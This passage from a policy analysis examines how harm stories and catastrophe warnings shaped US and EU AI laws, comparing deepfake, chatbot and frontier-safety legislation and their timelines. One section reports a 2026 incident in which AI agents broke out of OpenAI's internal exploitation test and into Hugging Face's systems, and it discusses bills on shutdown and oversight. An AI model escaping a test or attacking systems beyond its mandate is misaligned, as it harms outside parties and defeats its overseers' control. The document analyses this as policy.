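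The staff listed deepfakes among the AI risks that had already caused harm, citing the New Hampshire robocall investigation. SB 53 would not have prevented the robocall, which fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. Examples like this can persuade a legislator that AI causes harm, but they don't show that a frontier law would prevent that harm.

### The European Union and the launch of ChatGPT

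The European Union also had no identified victim when it adopted duties for developers of powerful models. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, mainly as a law on particular uses of AI. Legislators were still working on it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in 2023 they agreed on separate duties for general-purpose models. All developers of such models must document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

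The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Regulators can also consider other measures, such as how many people use the model, and a scientific panel can alert them to dangerous models below the threshold. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for ignoring such models.

ChatGPT's launch injured nobody, so it was not a focusing event by Birkland's definition. It could count as one under Kingdon's looser use of the term, because legislators could try the product themselves.

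The launch alone cannot explain the European duties, because the US Congress enacted nothing comparable after the same launch. The Europeans were already negotiating a broad AI bill and could add a chapter to it. Catastrophe warnings also peaked in 2023, so the product's influence is hard to separate from that of the warnings about its successors. The launch may have made the warnings easier to believe.

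### Whether warnings work or only weak laws pass

These laws could show that catastrophe warnings are enough to produce legislation, or that they produce it only after sponsors remove the provisions that would constrain developers.

The second reading describes the American laws fairly well. In both California and New York, the maximum fine fell by 90 percent between an earlier version and the final one. None of the three laws bans the release of a dangerous model or requires a developer to be able to shut one down. The European Act is an exception, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as disclose them.

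Yet sponsors of chatbot bills made similar concessions even though they could point to victims. SB 243 lost its outside audits, and the stricter AB 1064 failed despite the Raines' support. On both chatbots and frontier safety, Newsom vetoed a bill with costly duties and signed a milder one. Both chambers had passed all four bills, so the lack of a victim did not stop SB 1047 in the legislature.

Advocates for children and advocates of frontier rules each returned within a year of a veto and won a law. Adam's Law includes outside audits and lets families sue over harm, but SB 53 has neither provision. This suggests that a harm story may affect how much a law can require more than whether one passes. The comparison is not exact, because a possible ballot measure was putting pressure on the companies in the chatbot negotiations, and an SB 53 with audits would have imposed costs on some of the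 richest companies in the state.

Illinois complicates the second interpretation, since its legislature required audits without an identified victim and with support from two of the leading developers. The audits check whether a company complies with the law and keeps its own safety commitments, so a company with a weak safety framework could still pass.

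## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and what lawmakers did

When Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier law on 6 July 2026, its supporters still had no incident to cite. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents ran on its models.

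In 2026, an attack spread from OpenAI's test of an unreleased model to a real company. OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches that year, and another incident involved Australia's Medicare portal.

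The incidents soon became part of the general case for regulation. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described frontier models as having "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks". This description goes further than OpenAI's account, because the company's test had prompted the model to look for ways to attack.

### A focusing event without a victim the public could picture

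The Hugging Face break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden and, at the time, rare. It harmed a company and showed that worse damage was possible. Legislators seem to have learned of OpenAI's part in it at about the same time as the public.

The case is weaker on concentration of harm. The direct victim was a technology company, and similar attacks threaten everyone who depends on a computer network. These people are not organised and have no particular reason to think of themselves as a group, unlike parents of teenagers who use chatbots or people who live near a planned data centre.

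The break-in also had no individual victim to represent it and no visible injury, so no parent could testify about it and television had nothing to show. Legislators who wanted to explain the harm first had to explain a computer intrusion.

The cause was also open to dispute. OpenAI's agents got out of the test and into another company's systems, so OpenAI could not claim that its safeguards had worked, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. But a company in that position can still call the incident a test that went too far and argue for better testing, while critics can call it a loss of control and argue for a law.

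Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, presented the incident as a loss of control. She said a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Her account has the form of a harm story, with a culprit and a sequence of events, though the victim is a company. The remark appears in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), in which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the main federal bill on frontier AI.

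### When the FRONTIER Act began

That bill, H.R. 9925, was introduced in the House on 23 July, according to the official Congressional Record (2026) and the bill history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, instead gives June, which would put the bill before the attack and mean the break-in could not have prompted it.

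The confusion probably comes from an earlier text. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a blank where the bill number would go. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the two wanted comments before formally introducing a bill.

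The FRONTIER Act reached the House two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its main ideas were at least seven weeks old. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they judged whether a model posed a catastrophic risk, protected the weights of unreleased models and responded to safety incidents. The framework also had to cover risks from the company's internal use of a model, including the risk that the model would get around human oversight. Violations could have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day.

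The clause on internal use addressed the kind of incident that OpenAI reported a few weeks later, which involved an unreleased model the company was using internally. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream already included a proposal that fitted the problem.

Commentators linked the draft's appearance in June to other events. IAPP's *A View from DC* called it "probably not a coincidence" that the draft came so soon after the Illinois legislature passed its frontier bill, and in the same week as an executive order by President Trump. According to Roll Call, the order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* (2026), Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, pointed instead to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had brought to the administration's attention in April and described as too dangerous for public release. By his account,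 a catastrophe warning about an actual model helped produce the draft before any agent had broken into anything.

### What the bill requires

The FRONTIER Act would set duties by the size of the developer. These duties include model documentation, risk management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The largest developers would also undergo continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations", according to the summary on BillTrack50. Companies that only use AI tools built by others would have the lightest duties (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

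The secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order if a frontier model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring note that such an order could suspend or restrict a model's development, its release or its use inside the company. The power over internal use matters for a case like OpenAI's, because an order limited to released products would not cover a model still in testing. No state frontier law lets officials issue such an order.

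Little in the sponsors' announcement suggests that the break-in changed the bill's text. Of the six members of Congress who gave statements, only Houchin mentioned the break-in. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited the improvements since June to researchers, experts and civil society groups. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for audits of frontier developers, said that the bill used much of the feedback on the draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, but wanted clearer auditing provisions and no preemption of state laws until the federal replacements were ready.

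The incident may have sped up the bill's introduction. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay published a few days later, called seven weeks from draft to bill "fast for Congress on anything". But the sponsors had said in June that they meant to introduce a bill after gathering comments, and nobody outside their offices can tell whether they would have waited until the autumn without the incident.

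The bill soon lost any speed it had gained. LegiScan lists no action and no new sponsors between the referral to committee on 23 July and early September. By 18 November the bill had 11 cosponsors, up from five at the start, so most of that growth came in the weeks around the election rather than those after the break-in. The congressional calendar partly explains the delay. In September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing when the House returned in November and a floor vote in December on a package that combined the bill with other parts of the June draft.

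### A shutdown bill that might not cover the break-in

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is the bill that most looks like a response to the Hugging Face incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day.

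The bill fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. According to Broadband Breakfast, a reportable incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the sponsor probably did not write the bill around that attack.

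Two days is also very little time to write a bill and find a sponsor from the other party. Lieu had worried about the subject for years and signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. More likely, he and Moran already had much of the text ready, and the news made it a good week to introduce it. The date is weak evidence of a link to the news in any case, because House members introduced more than 30 bills that day. One would require disclosure of AI in political advertisements, and another, H.R. 9914, would settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about frontier risks.

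### Proposals after July

Later proposals address this kind of break-in more directly. Crowell & Moring list the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy in the Senate, and Trahan's CLAIM Act in the House. Both would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write security standards for organisations that use agents. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, published a framework that would require developers to report incidents, including the loss of control over an autonomous agent.

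In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. AI agents had done something similar in July. The idea of banning superintelligence is older than the break-ins, however.

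In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus intends to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, using its members' contacts to find the cause and inform Congress. Democrats and outside groups also want to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

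| Measure | Written before the break-in? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's frontier law | Yes, signed 6 July | Law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, in committee since May 2025 | Not law, no committee vote |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, released 4 June | Split into separate bills, none of them law |
| FRONTIER Act | Mostly, introduced 23 July | Not law, Trahan rewriting it |
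| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably in large part, introduced 23 July | Not law, in committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No, introduced in September | Not law |
| White House accord | No, signed 29 September | In effect, but voluntary |
| Trahan's new outline of the FRONTIER Act | No, released 19 November | No bill text |

Nearly five months after the attack, none of the federal bills had become law. That is too soon to refute the prediction that a frontier incident will produce frontier rules, because Birkland looked for effects over two years and Congress had spent much of the time away from Washington. But the prediction assumed that a proposal had already been drafted, and one had been. The delay therefore points to the other possible obstacles, which are opposition, disagreement about the remedy and the many stages at which Congress can stall.

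### The White House accord

President Trump responded on 29 September by signing an accord with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. AP reports that the accord relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left open the possibility of regulation later. Trump has spoken of "self-policing" by the industry.

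An accord can start at once, without committee approval or 60 Senate votes. It also gives the public some reason to think the government has acted, which may reduce the pressure for a statute. But companies can leave or reinterpret a voluntary agreement, and an auditor the company chooses has less power than one the law requires. The form of the accord also resembled the policy Trump had adopted in June, which made federal reviews of frontier models voluntary. The break-ins may have persuaded him to ask more of the companies, but he did not change his mind about compulsion.

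The accord soon faced a credibility problem unrelated to agents. In November a personal scandal involving Huang raised fears that advanced chips had reached China, and he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, cited him as proof that technology executives could not be left to regulate themselves. AP linked the growing urgency in Congress that week to Huang's hearings. Unlike the break-ins, the scandal involved a person the public could recognise and blame.

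### Data centres and the exit poll

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, and many commentators read the result as a vote on AI. Most of their evidence concerns data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on.

Commentators most often cite a figure from an NBC News exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring combine these into 56 percent and describe the question as covering "AI and data centers". Lau and colleagues also describe the question as covering both. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions only data centres.

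The poll cannot show that the break-ins moved voters, whichever wording NBC used. If NBC asked about data centres alone, the answers don't directly measure views on agents or catastrophe. If it asked about AI and data centres together, a voter worried about an electricity bill and one worried about losing control of AI would have given the same answer.

The rest of the polling points towards local concerns. In the NBC poll, 76 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Most Republicans in the CBS News exit poll also opposed one nearby, though they still voted mostly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters worried more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy than about data centres. They also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which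 let them vote on that issue alone.

Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that political committees that favoured faster AI development got poor results for their money.

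Some claims that voters punished politicians for supporting AI are weaker than they look. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records it classed as favourable to AI. This figure needs to be compared with the records of Republicans who won. If most of them had similar records, it shows only that Republicans lost seats in a bad year for their party.

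Unlike the break-ins, data centres stand in particular places where neighbours can see them, and people connect them with their own electricity bills. The difference showed on 9 November, when the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that, among other things, directs the federal energy regulator to protect customers from the costs of supplying data centres. No frontier safety bill had come as far, though this bill also changes energy permitting more broadly, so the vote was not purely a test of concern about data centres.

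### Jobs, older worries and the companies' own warnings

Fear for jobs may explain part of the mood. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres had come to represent voters' fear of losing their livelihoods to AI, as well as rising energy prices. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. A vote against a data centre can thus express a wider distrust of AI, but the polls do not show how much of that distrust concerns jobs and how much concerns safety.

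Much of the demand for regulation also predates July. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from earlier in the year in which 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September, 64 percent told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing "too fast". The two polls used different questions, so they cannot show whether opinion changed after the break-ins, but the earlier one shows that a majority was already dissatisfied.

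Warnings from inside the AI industry are the strongest alternative to the break-ins as an explanation for new bills. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office says that his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have a federal centre track how far AI contributes to building new AI, "responds directly" to the statement. Sponsors seldom say so plainly what prompted a bill, which in this case was a catastrophe warning.

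This statement asked for something specific, unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, and its signatories could point to systems already doing part of the research. The break-ins probably made such warnings easier to believe, which is different from putting the subject on the agenda.

The new version of the FRONTIER Act shows several of these influences. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan wants to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The expanded reporting fits the lessons of the break-ins, and the disclosure and audits fit the employees' warning. A third change, which would let states keep stricter laws, answers critics who had attacked the June draft before either event. Among them were Lieu and the other leaders of a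 House Democratic commission on AI, who had said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

The election made those critics harder to ignore. House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, and Trahan published her outline the next day. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification. Nat Purser of AVERI told AP that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and several states had passed laws.

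## How much faster: time from incident or warning to law

Nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, Congress had passed no frontier AI law. Its law against sexual deepfakes took longer than that, either 19 months or more than seven years, depending on when the count begins. Any claim that harm stories produce laws faster also depends on when the count begins.

For each of seven American laws, the table gives the time from two starting dates to the day a governor or the president signed it. For a harm-specific law, the dates are the first known harm and the later event that made the harm widely known. The frontier laws followed warnings, which have no first victim, so their dates are the extinction statement of May 2023 and Scott Wiener's filing of SB 1047 in February 2024. The table omits the FCC's 18-day robocall ruling because no legislature voted on it.

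| Law and date signed | Earlier start | Months | Later start | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire's election deepfake law, July 2024 | Biden robocall, January 2024 | 6 | Same event | 6 |
| Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Sexual deepfakes spread online, late 2017 | About 90 | School cases in Texas and New Jersey, October 2023 | 19 |
| California's SB 243, October 2025 | Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | 20 | His mother's lawsuit, October 2024 | 12 |
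| California's Adam's Law, September 2026 | Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | 17 | His parents' lawsuit, August 2025 | 12 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | 28 | SB 1047 filed, February 2024 | 20 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | 31 | SB 1047 filed, February 2024 | 22 |
| Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | 37 | SB 1047 filed, February 2024 | 29 |

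Measured from the earlier dates, the four harm-specific laws took 33 months on average and the three frontier laws took 32. Measured from the later dates, the averages are 12 and 24 months, so the harm-specific laws look twice as fast. The Take It Down Act accounts for most of this shift. It is the slowest law in the table when measured from the earlier date, but it took a month less than SB 53 when measured from the later one.

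Comparing a single pair of cases can give very different answers depending on the starting events. SB 243 took 20 months from Setzer's death, and SB 53 took 20 months from the filing of SB 1047. If SB 243 is measured from the lawsuit and SB 53 from the extinction statement, SB 243 was 16 months faster.

The fairer starting point is the date when legislators could first have known of the problem. For the chatbot deaths, that is the date of the lawsuit, because hardly anyone outside the families had heard of them before then. For sexual deepfakes, it is much closer to the earlier date, because the press was already covering them by early 2018.

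According to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), President Trump signed the first federal law on deepfakes on 20 December 2019, as part of the annual defence bill. It ordered a report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes, required the government to tell Congress about foreign deepfake campaigns aimed at American elections, and set up a prize for detection technology. Congress took about two years to respond to a feared use of deepfakes, though only with reporting requirements and a prize. It took another 65 months to pass a law on a use that was already hurting women.

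Texas and California passed election deepfake laws in 2019, before any such deepfake had caused trouble in an American election.

The same test could lengthen the intervals for frontier laws, since researchers had published warnings about human extinction long before 2023. But few legislators had paid attention to those warnings, and the May 2023 statement was hard to miss, so its date is a defensible starting point.

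### Where the time went

SB 53 and SB 243 are the closest comparison because the same legislature passed them in the same year. SB 53 became law 28 months after the extinction statement. Wiener filed SB 1047 about eight months after the statement, Governor Newsom vetoed it eight months later, and he signed SB 53 twelve months after the veto. Had he signed SB 1047, California would have had a frontier law 16 months after the statement, only four months longer than SB 243 took after the lawsuit.

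The lawsuit over Setzer's death came about eight months after he died. SB 243 was filed about three months after the lawsuit and became law a little over eight months later.

Once filed, the two bills moved at about the same speed. Wiener and Steve Padilla both filed theirs in January 2025, and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation* lists them as signed on 29 September and 13 October. California's legislature works to fixed annual deadlines, so successful bills from the same year tend to take about as long to pass, whatever prompted them. A harm story can therefore save time mainly by getting a bill filed sooner or by preventing a defeat that delays it by a year. Harm stories did not prevent the veto of AB 1064, and its supporters waited eleven months after it for Adam's Law.

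### Incidents that have led to no law

The table includes only cases that ended in a law. Cases without one have no interval yet, but leaving them out lowers the averages and makes both kinds of argument look faster than they are. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on election deepfakes 34 months after the robocall, none on companion chatbots 33 months after Setzer's death, and none on frontier AI 42 months after the extinction statement. The exception is sexual deepfakes, on which Congress did pass a law, with the support of the large platforms.

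Incidents that never led to a bill are also missing. For instance, nobody has a full list of schools where pupils made fake nude pictures of classmates, so nobody can calculate what share of such cases prompted a legislator to act.

Existing databases of AI incidents would not solve this, because they depend on what the press reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows that after California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, the AI Incident Database recorded an increase in risk from autonomous vehicles because press coverage had jumped. The state's collision records showed Cruise's crashes falling almost to zero. A bill also brings more coverage to the incident that led to it, so a sample from such a database will overrepresent incidents that produced legislation.

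### How many laws on each subject

Counting enacted laws doesn't require choosing a start date, but trackers define an AI law so differently that four counts for 2025 vary widely.

- MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for its clients, found 144 laws among 1,208 bills, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Its definition is broad. As MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains, it includes task forces, budget items, autonomous vehicles and facial recognition.
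- Researchers at New York University counted 159 laws in CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025). They found that states preferred narrow statutes to broad ones that year.
- The Transparency Coalition (2025), which campaigns for AI regulation, counted 73 laws by late October among nearly 600 bills.
- The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210 of them, of which 20 had passed.

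The largest total is eight times the smallest, but the enactment rates are similar, at 12 percent for MultiState and the Transparency Coalition and a little under 10 percent for the Future of Privacy Forum. MultiState notes that fewer than 15 percent of all state bills become law on average, so AI bills do not fail unusually often.

Rates vary more by subject. The next table combines three sources. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) gives figures from partway through that year's legislative season. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, by Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, analyses bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures listed from 2019 to 2024. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts chatbot laws up to 1 July.

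| Subject | Source and period | Bills | Laws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | MultiState, 2025 | 301 | 68 | 23% |
| Studies and task forces | Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, 2019–2024 | 169 | 36 | 21% |
| Government's own use of AI | MultiState, 2025 | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| Government's own use of AI | Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, 2019–2024 | 296 | 52 | 18% |
| Companion chatbots | Brennen, first half of 2026 | More than 100 | 14 | Under 14% |
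| Health care | MultiState, 2025 | 83 | 9 | 11% |
| Private companies' use of AI | Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, 2019–2024 | 264 | 23 | 9% |

Deepfake bills were at least three times as likely to pass as other AI bills. When MultiState made this count, fewer than 11 percent of the 1,080 AI bills introduced, or at most 118, had become law. Of those, 68 were deepfake laws, so at most 50 of the 779 other bills (about 6 percent) had passed.

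But bills on studies and on the government's own use of AI passed almost as often as deepfake bills, although they seldom have a victim behind them. As with deepfake bills, no powerful company has much reason to oppose them. Using a third tracker, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, found the same pattern in a stronger form. States had passed 44 of 114 bills on "responsible governance", or 39 percent, and the researchers suspected that such bills meet little ideological resistance. Chatbot bills, despite their sympathetic victims, passed only at about the average rate. These figures support the view that once a bill is introduced, a lack of opposition matters more than a victim.

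There are too few frontier bills to calculate a reliable enactment rate. Brennen reports that "a handful" of states introduced frontier bills in 2026, and only Illinois enacted one. If a handful means five or six, the rate is between 17 and 20 percent, which is higher than the rate for chatbots, but one more law would double it and one fewer would reduce it to zero. With so few bills, the rate also depends heavily on what counts as a frontier law. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists Virginia's HB 797 alongside laws on frontier developers, although that law only directs a state commission to look into independent verification.

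The main difference is in the number of bills. Legislators filed about 300 on deepfakes in 2025 and more than 100 on chatbots in the first half of 2026, but only a handful on frontier models. Harm stories may have most of their effect by persuading legislators in many states to file bills. That is hard to prove, because a deepfake bill is also much easier to write than a frontier-model bill.

### Laws that regulate AI companies

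Most state AI laws place no duties on the companies that make or use AI. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them (12 percent), passed by only twelve states, regulated AI developers or businesses that use AI. Hayden wrote the memo to rebut the White House's claim of a burdensome patchwork of state laws, so a low figure suited his argument. But MultiState, whose clients have many different interests, found something similar for 2025, when 28 of 144 laws imposed such duties.

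Most of the 26 laws on MultiState's provisional list were narrow. Fifteen each applied to deployers in a single field, such as health insurers or food delivery platforms, and six applied to specific types of products, mostly chatbots that could pass for health professionals or companions. SB 53 was the only frontier safety law on the list because New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act.

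Most deepfake laws punish the person who made or shared the fake, while frontier laws regulate an industry. Comparing totals, such as 67 deepfake laws in one year against one or two frontier laws, therefore mixes changes to the criminal code with industry regulation. It would be fairer to compare frontier laws with chatbot laws, which also place duties on companies. Hayden found ten chatbot laws from 2023 to 2025, and Brennen found 14 in the first half of 2026. On that measure, harm-specific laws still outnumber frontier laws by roughly eight to one.

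### Double counting, copying and unfinished sessions

A single law can appear under several subjects, so shares by subject cannot be added together. Hayden's eight main categories add up to 387 laws, although he examined only 276. His four kinds of deepfake law add up to 87, although he gives the total as 82. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn found that about half of the bills fell into one category and a third into two, but one Washington law fell into eight. These counts also ignore how much of a law concerns AI, so a budget with one line on AI training can count as much as SB 53.

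The trackers' counts also conflict. Denford and colleagues reported that, when they first counted the bills of 2025, none of those against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material had become law. MultiState found dozens that had. The Brookings tracker that Denford and colleagues used may have missed laws that added AI to existing criminal statutes, or the researchers may have counted too early. MultiState's own figures are not fully consistent, because it gave 68 as both the total number of deepfake laws and the number on sexual deepfakes, though some of the laws it listed concerned commercial replicas of people's voices and faces.

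Two features of legislative procedure distort the enactment rates. In New York and several other states, sponsors often file the same bill in both chambers. MultiState counts each New York pair as two bills but, if enacted, as one law, which makes the rate look too low. Most legislatures also run on two-year sessions, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, so a bill that had not passed by the end of 2025 could still pass in 2026. Denford and colleagues found that 80 percent of bills on transparency and trust were still active in October 2025.

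Because states copy one another's bills, the number of AI laws is a poor guide to how many legislatures decided independently. The American Civil Liberties Union and a centre at Brown University compared the text of 1,804 state and federal bills and report that bills often borrow and refine one another's language (ACLU and CNTR 2026). A ban on sexual deepfakes is easier to copy than a frontier AI law because it is short and fits into any state's criminal code, whereas a frontier law needs definitions, reporting rules and an agency able to understand the reports. If 30 states copy one good draft, that adds 30 laws, but the original incident may have persuaded only the first legislature. The others may have acted because the text was available and had already passed elsewhere.

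### What a better study would look like

A better study would begin with a list of incidents and warnings chosen by fixed criteria, whether or not a law followed. Court filings, police records and school reports would be better sources for incidents than news stories. For each incident or warning, the researchers would record its dates and its coverage in each state.

They would then use event history analysis, which follows every state month by month and estimates how likely a state without a law was to pass one in a given month. Its main advantage is that states that never act stay in the data as not having acted yet, so the missing cases described above would count. The study would have to account for whether the legislature was in session, which party controlled it, whether neighbouring states already had a law, and how much the bill would cost companies. Comparing the texts of bills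 would help separate states that responded to an incident from those that copied a neighbour.

No published study appears to have measured this for AI. The nearest methods come from research on policy diffusion, the spread of policies from one government to another. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) compared many policies by the wealth, urbanisation, ideology and legislative professionalism of the states that adopted them first. The same approach could show whether deepfake laws spread differently from other popular criminal laws.

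Researchers studying AI laws have mostly looked at which states act. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) found that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising, and that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protection bills. Denford and colleagues looked at combinations of six conditions, including income, education, the business environment and party. Neither team included incidents, so their results can't show how much an incident matters, but a study that did include incidents could use these other factors as controls.

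*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a direct test. It scored eleven real policy measures for public concern, using opinion polls, and for cost to industry. All three measures with high public concern and low cost had passed. Four of the five that experts favoured, but that were expensive and aroused little public concern, had failed. The exception was the European Union's transparency rules for general-purpose models, whose passage the paper attributed to a strong regulatory culture.

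Eleven cases are too few to establish much, and the researchers coded them after the outcomes were known. Public concern is also not the same as an incident. Deepfakes scored about 0.85 out of 1 for public concern, but the polls cannot show whether people were worried because of a particular scandal or because they could easily imagine being victims. Since all three successful measures in the first group were popular and cheap, the test cannot separate the effect of a harm story from that of weak opposition.

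The same researchers also had language models play politicians, companies and voters. In one run, they set a vetoed frontier AI bill in the week after a catastrophic AI attack, and its estimated chance of passing rose to 82 percent. That estimate is a language model's prediction of how politicians would act, and the imagined attack was far worse than the break-ins of 2026. Evidence from actual frontier laws will be scarce for years, since only three states have passed them.

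## The view that harm-specific laws lead to frontier rules

Harm-specific laws far outnumber frontier laws, but some advocates expect them to lead to more frontier laws. A legislature that has regulated chatbots has staff who know the products and the companies, and it may have an office that handles complaints. It has also learned how voters react. This experience makes a frontier bill more familiar when one is introduced a year or two later.

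Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who proposed a frontier bill and a chatbot bill in 2026, comes close to holding this view. "Both bills really come from the same place," he told Deseret News (2026), meaning that AI was already shaping children's lives and the rules had not caught up. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, also treats the two subjects as one. A declaration on its website calls for companies to test whether chatbots increase suicidal thinking, and for AI development never to irreversibly limit people's control over their future.

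An essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center gives a reason to link harm-specific laws with frontier rules. The essayist argues that if companies can't reliably stop a chatbot from encouraging a 14-year-old to kill himself, they have little hope of controlling a system more capable than any human. The argument is more convincing as a claim about companies than about models. A chatbot that goes along with a distressed user and an agent that breaks out of a test fail in different ways and need different fixes. But a company that cuts its testing short to beat a rival could cause either failure, and requiring companies to publish and follow a safety plan would address that.

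### Expertise, offices and shared duties

Fiefia's career somewhat supports the idea that legislators learn from narrow laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that in his first year he wrote the Utah Digital Choice Act, which lets people move their data between social media companies. TechBuzz News (2026) describes his frontier bill, HB 286, as building on Utah's recent regulation of social media. However, he had also worked in sales at Google, so he knew the industry before he wrote any law.

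In California, work on frontier rules may instead have informed the harm-specific laws. Scott Wiener filed the frontier bill SB 1047 almost a year before Steve Padilla filed the chatbot bill SB 243. The Assembly committee that analysed Adam's Law, the strictest chatbot law, in 2026 had already analysed SB 1047, so its staff had encountered the catastrophe warnings first.

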